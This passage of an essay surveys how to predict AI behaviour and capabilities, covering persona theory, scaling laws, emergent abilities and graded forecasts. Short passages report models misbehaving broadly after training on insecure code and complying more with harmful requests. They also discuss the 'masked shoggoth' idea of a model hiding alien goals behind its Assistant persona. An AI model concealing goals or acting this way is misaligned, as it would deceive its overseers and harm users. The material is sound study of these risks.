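Another argument for predicting an AI as one would a person starts from how models are trained. To predict the next word of a story or an online argument, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant". They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character, and argue that a reader can sensibly predict a character's actions from its personality even if the author is nothing like a person.

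The idea may explain why training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave more widely. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's software is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, writing it shows only that the character follows instructions. The explanation is good, but it came after the results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Hunter and colleagues found that training models for cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is harder to anticipate by thinking about cooperative people.

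Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers probably did not train deliberately. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Research on models' internal activity provides more direct support. Strengthening some of the patterns that appear when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too.

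On this view, an AI can be expected to behave like the particular character its training selected rather than like the average person, and developers mostly select for a helpful and considerate character. GPT-4o gave away almost half its tokens, which fits this view well. But it also defected 90% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, which seems less considerate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 of 100 tokens but never cooperated, and it is hard to imagine one person doing both. However, the options in the prisoner's dilemma had neutral labels and GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning, so its choice may partly reflect a preference for one label.

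### Where the resemblance may be shallow

The opposing view is that models have learned how people write without acquiring anything like a stable personality. If so, predicting a model's choices as if it were a person should work in familiar situations and fail in unusual ones. Changes that wouldn't matter much to a person should also sometimes change the model's choice. If models do simulate coherent characters, someone who knows the character should be able to predict its choices in new situations too.

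*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that ratings, prices, the order of options and small nudges strongly influenced which products AI agents chose. It also cites earlier experiments in which nudges affected AI agents significantly more than people. Someone who expected the agents to choose as human shoppers do would probably have predicted the direction of these effects but underestimated their size.

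Models also don't always choose in line with the values they state. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared stated values with choices in 24 models and found that the match depended heavily on how researchers asked. The match improved when models could say they had no preference between abstract values. When they could also stay neutral about concrete scenarios, many consistently did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A low correlation may mean that a model has no firm preference, or that the question gave it an easy way to avoid choosing. Either way, asking a chatbot what it values is an unreliable way to predict what it will do.

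Marks and colleagues discuss errors that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these errors to the model's limited abilities, just as a novelist who is bad at chemistry might make mistakes when writing a brilliant chemist. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the same explanation could excuse any failed prediction. Choices like those in He and colleagues' experiment are a better test because giving away 30 tokens takes no more skill than giving away 50.

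Another, less reassuring possibility, which some writers call the "masked shoggoth" after a fictional monster, is that the underlying model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. Its behaviour would look human until it had a reason to stop playing that role, so accurate predictions in ordinary use would be poor evidence of how it would act in extreme situations. Marks and colleagues see few signs of this in current models, but they are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains the models' behaviour.

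One of their experiments is hard to explain with a simple version of the character view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, Claude would help poison a city's water supply. The model's task was to continue the user's message, not to write Claude's reply. It assigned an 88% probability to heads and 1% to tails. The same effect appeared in many variations of the experiment. Before the training that shapes the Assistant, the model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. A forecaster who expected the Assistant's preferences to affect only the Assistant's own words would have mispredicted this result.

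## Scale effects and failed extrapolation

The forecasters in these experiments were predicting what existing models would do. To predict what a model that nobody has trained yet will do, a forecaster usually extrapolates from smaller or older ones. This works very well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for its success at particular tasks.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure a model's error in predicting text by its loss. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the preceding text. This is 0.69 if the model gave the token a 50% chance and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The loss is the average of these values over a large body of text. Perplexity, another common measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average,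 as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as developers use more computation, data or parameters (another word for weights). A simple version for a model with *N* parameters is

*L* = (*N*/*c*)^*α*,

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. Suppose *α* is −0.05. Ten times as many parameters then multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the starting size. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 and then to 2.38.

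*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) reports that these curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compares computation, data and parameters to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where adding more of one does little good if there is too little of another. Loss can't fall forever, because no reader could predict every word of a text. But the curves are reliable enough that developers can estimate the loss of a very expensive model before training it.

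### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums such as 348 + 517 make up a tiny part of that text. A model could become much better at addition with hardly any effect on its loss. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) shows that performance on a specific task can improve abruptly as language models get larger, which makes it hard to predict from smaller models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects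 on which guessing gives 25%. The 280-billion version scored 60%.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

GPT-3's developers misdiagnosed one of its failures. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change. A version of PaLM trained with about as much computation as GPT-3 failed, but one trained with about ten times as much succeeded.

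The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. In one early experiment, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same method to work in smaller models of a different design.

### The scoring-rule reply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of success is *p*^10:

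| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The success rate rises more than eightfold from the first row to the last, even though accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test and seem to have no ability.

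Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, performance improved steadily with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. That share would be less striking if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. In a more direct test, they looked at LaMDA, a family of Google models whose performance had jumped on multiple-choice tasks. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

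They acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't really independent, and that their results don't rule out genuine emergent abilities.

### What the reply leaves unexplained

If each of GPT-3's answers to the addition problems has three digits and errors are independent, the formula converts success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy per digit rises less abruptly than the success rate, but the largest model is still more than twice as accurate on each digit as the next largest. It is also 13 times the size, and without results for sizes in between, we can't tell whether the improvement was sudden.

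Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule and called it an incomplete explanation. It doesn't explain why a model's individual steps become better than guesswork. They also found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still close to chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

Even a forecaster who knows the formula has to predict the accuracy per token, and a small error there produces a larger error in the predicted success rate. Someone who expects 0.97 when the true figure is 0.95 will predict a success rate of 74% instead of 60%.

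Users may also need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong token may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that for general capabilities the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. It adds that researchers may find a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which is too late to help forecast it.

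Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and found that their scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval, improved only after loss had fallen below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models that were trained to add numbers, using different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. If half of such models almost always succeed and half almost always fail, a forecast of 50% success matches the average but is far off for every individual model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains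 some reported jumps but not all.

Wei and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues show that simple extrapolation would have failed to predict the jumps. Neither group asked forecasters to predict them in advance, so their evidence doesn't measure how wrong people were.

### Predicting a task from smaller models

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice results are also hard to extrapolate because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the likeliest wrong one 1%, with the rest going to other text. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, in line with the trend, but the model now chooses the wrong one.

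They measured this effect in five families of models, none with more than 13 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the relationship, so a smoother score is not always easier to predict.

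More recent results are mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that, after a suitable transformation, task performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. Later that year, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reported that accuracy on several popular benchmarks could be predicted directly from the training budget.

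Both findings may be right. A developer who plans a series of models can keep the data and methods similar, which isn't possible for someone comparing models from different companies. Popular benchmarks may also be easier to predict than unusual tasks. Where a straight line fails to predict results, another curve might still work.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many open models to predict how accuracy on a task will change, rather than choosing a curve in advance. The network bases its prediction on the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The method relies on a record of results for the task, which may give little warning of an ability that has not yet begun to appear.

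Performance also depends on how much information the prompt contains. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accurately predicted the performance of two Llama-2 models by accounting for this as well as training computation. Someone who only has to choose between models may just need to predict how they will rank. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts this ranking by measuring how well each model predicts the steps of an expert's solution.

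### When larger models do worse

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describes a public contest with prizes for tasks that show this pattern. It produced 11 datasets and four proposed causes:

- The model repeats a text it has memorised instead of following the instructions.
- It imitates undesirable patterns in its training data.
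- It answers an easier question than the one it was asked.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

A model asked to end a proverb with an unusual word may give the usual ending instead, and a larger model may be more prone to this because it is more likely to have memorized the proverb. Vision-language models made a similar mistake when they answered that a four-eared rabbit had two ears. A model may also answer an easier question than the one it was asked. Suppose someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. A model asked whether the bet was wise may answer no because the person lost money.

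Many of the declines didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with size and then rose again. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on all 11 was U-shaped or flat. When the example also included reasoning steps, performance on many tasks improved steadily with size. Someone who extended the original downward trends would have been wrong about most of these tasks. McKenzie also reports performance that rises at first and then falls.

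Inverse scaling still occurs on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, smaller Llama models got 48–68% right and the largest got 41–54%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the problems were chosen for showing this pattern. But the pattern appeared in four model families, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

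### Reading scores in a straight line

A forecaster can also go wrong by extending a test score in a straight line. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a gain of two points means different things in different parts of the range. One way to allow for this is to convert a success rate *p* to log-odds,

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, nearly as large as going from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far larger than going from 10% to 12% (0.20).

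Suppose the best model scores 2% on a test one year and 4% the next. These are two possible forecasts for later years:

| Year | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% |
| 4 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 12% | 42% |
| 7 | 14% | 60% |

If the second column of forecasts is right, a straight-line forecast will be two points too low in year 3 and 46 points too low in year 7. Someone who then draws a new line through the last two results will predict 78%, 96% and 114% for the next three years, but the model will score 75%, 86% and 93%. They may conclude that progress has slowed, even though its pace in log-odds hasn't changed.

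A small rise may also be chance. On a test of 100 questions, going from 2% to 4% means two more right answers.

Log-odds are not a true scale of ability. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis discusses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It assumes that the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark equal

*a*(*C* − *D*),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would change the size of the steps.

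*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes tests that a model passes whenever a hidden score exceeds a threshold. If the hidden score follows a bell curve, raising the pass rate from 2% to 4% is about 70% as large a step as raising it from 10% to 20%, compared with nearly 90% in log-odds. The step from 2% to 4% is still almost three times as large as the step from 10% to 12%, so the warning about straight lines doesn't depend on using log-odds.

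Lewis also points out that the practical value of a gain may follow neither scale. An autopilot that is right 90% of the time is useless, while a system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 5% of its attempts could be extremely valuable.

### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The original scaling laws describe pre-training but not reinforcement learning or the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, which announced the reasoning model o3, reported that performance also rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. A forecaster who followed only pre-training loss would have missed these gains.

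Jared Kaplan, who led an influential 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, recently compared loss with Anthropic's own index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
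| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, but it came third on the index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Because the models differ in their training methods, these comparisons don't isolate scale the way the GPT-3 family does. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still treats loss as useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

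Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 and argued that they are key to understanding progress in AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several limits of loss as a measure that Pachocki accepts. For example, loss isn't closely tied to tests that people can act on, and nobody knows how low it can go.

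Improvements made outside pre-training seem to be large. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity improve over time about half as fast as the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend would have underestimated later scores. Lewis cautions that changes in the benchmarks could have produced some of the apparent acceleration.

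Even a trend in loss can change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, data and parameters rather than to the date. To predict next year's loss, a forecaster also has to predict how much computation developers will use and how much their methods will improve.

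More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The researchers designed these tasks to show the effect, so the results don't measure how often it happens.

### Workers who misjudge what scale buys

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) use a mathematical model to study how misjudging the benefits of a larger AI affects people's work. A worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker then spends some time checking and correcting the result. Spending more time on each project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows how large the AI is but may misjudge how much that size improves the AI's work.

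Suppose the worker has 100 hours, and setting up a project takes one hour. If the AI succeeds with probability *a*, and the worker spends *t* hours checking each project, the expected number of successful projects is

[1 − (1 − *a*)*e*^−*t*] × 100/(1 + *t*).

The worker chooses the *t* that would give the most successes if their belief about *a* were correct. A worker who greatly overrates the AI might get these results:

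| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker expects | Checking time per project | Successful projects | Successes with accurate beliefs |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| No AI | – | 69 minutes | 32 | 32 |
| 11% | 29% | 37 minutes | 32 | 34 |
| 20% | 50% | None | 20 | 36 |

The larger AI is nearly twice as likely as the smaller one to succeed on its own, but replacing the smaller AI with it cuts the number of successes from 32 to 20 because the worker stops checking too early. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox and prove that it can happen whenever workers overrate the benefit of scale by a large enough factor.

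Underrating the AI is less harmful. A worker who expected nothing from the larger AI would keep spending 69 minutes on each project and complete about 35 successfully, almost as many as with accurate beliefs. Qi and Wang prove that a larger AI never reduces the output of workers who underrate it, though they gain less than they could.

The paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that workers misjudge the AI but doesn't measure how many do or by how much. All projects in the model are alike, and workers don't learn from the results. Qi and Wang argue that misjudgements can persist in practice because new AI models arrive faster than people learn about the old ones. But a worker who had stopped checking and saw 80 of 100 projects fail would probably start checking again.

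## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Forecasters predicting next year's AI systems have to guess how fast developers will improve them and what the improvements will make possible. Since 2022, several groups have collected such predictions in writing, and enough time has passed to score many of them. Most were too low, but some were very accurate and a few were too high.

### A tournament in 2022

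Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred:

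| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

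The timing of the gold medal depended partly on that year's problems. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If one more problem had been that hard, the systems might have missed gold. But this would probably have delayed the result by only a year, since Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

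The participants overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain their low forecasts for AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000.

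Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Yet individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so this result doesn't show that a simple formula would have predicted the AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend formula.

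### A survey about 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares the median forecasts with the results:

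| Measure | Before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

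On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, and the OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low. These two errors are about the same size in log-odds, because gains are harder near the top of the scale.

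The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because some respondents guessed too low and others too high, so it was less impressive than it looks. People who answered before o3's announcement had a median about 30 points below the eventual result, while those who answered afterward had a median about 10 points too high. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3, with a reported score of 24%, had passed the first group's forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

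Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, which is good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. About a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful forecasters than the rest.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Respondents wrongly expected that models would not give non-experts much useful help with such weapons.

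They also overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's respondents were mostly early in their careers. The Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited prominent people for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer a survey each month, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

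In 2025 the median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of experts had a central forecast of at least 90%. By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The best score can't go down, so at least three-quarters of the experts' forecasts for 2030 are already too low.

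Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026. The top score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, and the best system scored 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. Forecasters disagreed a lot, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, although the median forecasts were low.

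The panel has also made predictions about time horizons. The research organisation METR gives AI systems software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds about 80% of the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, so most of the increase that experts had expected by December had already happened.

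Todd had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October considered that forecast on track. Todd's panel forecasts of AI use at work and AI company revenue were also within the stated ranges, though the revenue forecast may prove too high. So forecasters do not seem bound to underestimate AI progress.

Experts and superforecasters have since slightly raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040. Among those who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026, the average answer rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 points for superforecasters on a ten-point scale.

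### When AI would solve a famous problem

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. According to Todd, in a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. One earlier sign came in May when, according to The Washington Post, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture.

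The panel's experts seemed much more optimistic than the researchers. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. But the two groups may have had similar expectations for the near future. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026, and the experts' 60% chance by 2040 implies about 7%. A forecaster who expected the chance to grow as AI improved would have given even less for 2026. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and later called this "woefully off".

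The question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), is stricter. It requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the median forecast of December 2035, which comes from only 17 forecasters, isn't directly comparable with the others.

The 2054 figure is also less precise than it looks. The survey is part of a series that began in 2016 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*), in which respondents give pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 50% chance by 2050. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. The choice of method could move the median by some years, but probably not enough to explain a 28-year error.

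Answers in the series can also change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. If one year of progress can move a forecast by 13 years, the reasons for the original forecast can't have been very firm.

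### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February, they estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to 75%, or 16 months.

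The overall figure combines results that differ widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at a rate of about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. For time horizons, the result depends on which forecast we use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

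Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They got 65% by grouping the predictions by category before averaging. Averaging all the predictions individually gives 75%, which they consider less informative. Todd points out that *AI 2027* described the course its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

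In November 2026, the same team concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up AI research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They relied mainly on METR's rough estimate for Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Having just found their scenario too fast, they had become too cautious about one of its central claims.

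Leaders of AI companies have made bolder predictions, and *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists several that failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. By September 2026, the site had settled five predictions and judged only one correct, that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025.

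Five predictions are too few for a success rate to mean much, and those on the site are chosen for being the most attention-grabbing ones. Some are also hard to grade. Whether agents had "joined the workforce", for example, depends on what the phrase means, since Anthropic's coding agent was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

Todd thinks company leaders predicted progress only slightly too early, and that someone would have done well to expect in six to 18 months what leaders said would happen in six. Even an 18-month wait is a small error compared with the researchers' 28 years, although the two errors concern different things. Leaders also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

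### The reasons forecasters gave

Several of these forecasters explained their reasoning, some in writing at the time and others after they learned the results.

One common problem was an out-of-date starting point. AI Digest's survey gave respondents a revenue figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of the year, the figure had risen to about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the old figure. Applying the same growth to the newer figure would have given a forecast of $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8 times and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

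Murphy and colleagues similarly told experts that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in the United States, but a later version of the same research implied about 4%. When a forecast is wrong because its starting figure was wrong, the missing fact explains the error without any of the five causes. A starting figure that is too low doesn't always make forecasts too low. Some people who forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified started from 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%, and the median forecast was still too high.

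Another reason was doubt about whether a recent acceleration would last. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a 14 January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The record was then about five hours. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

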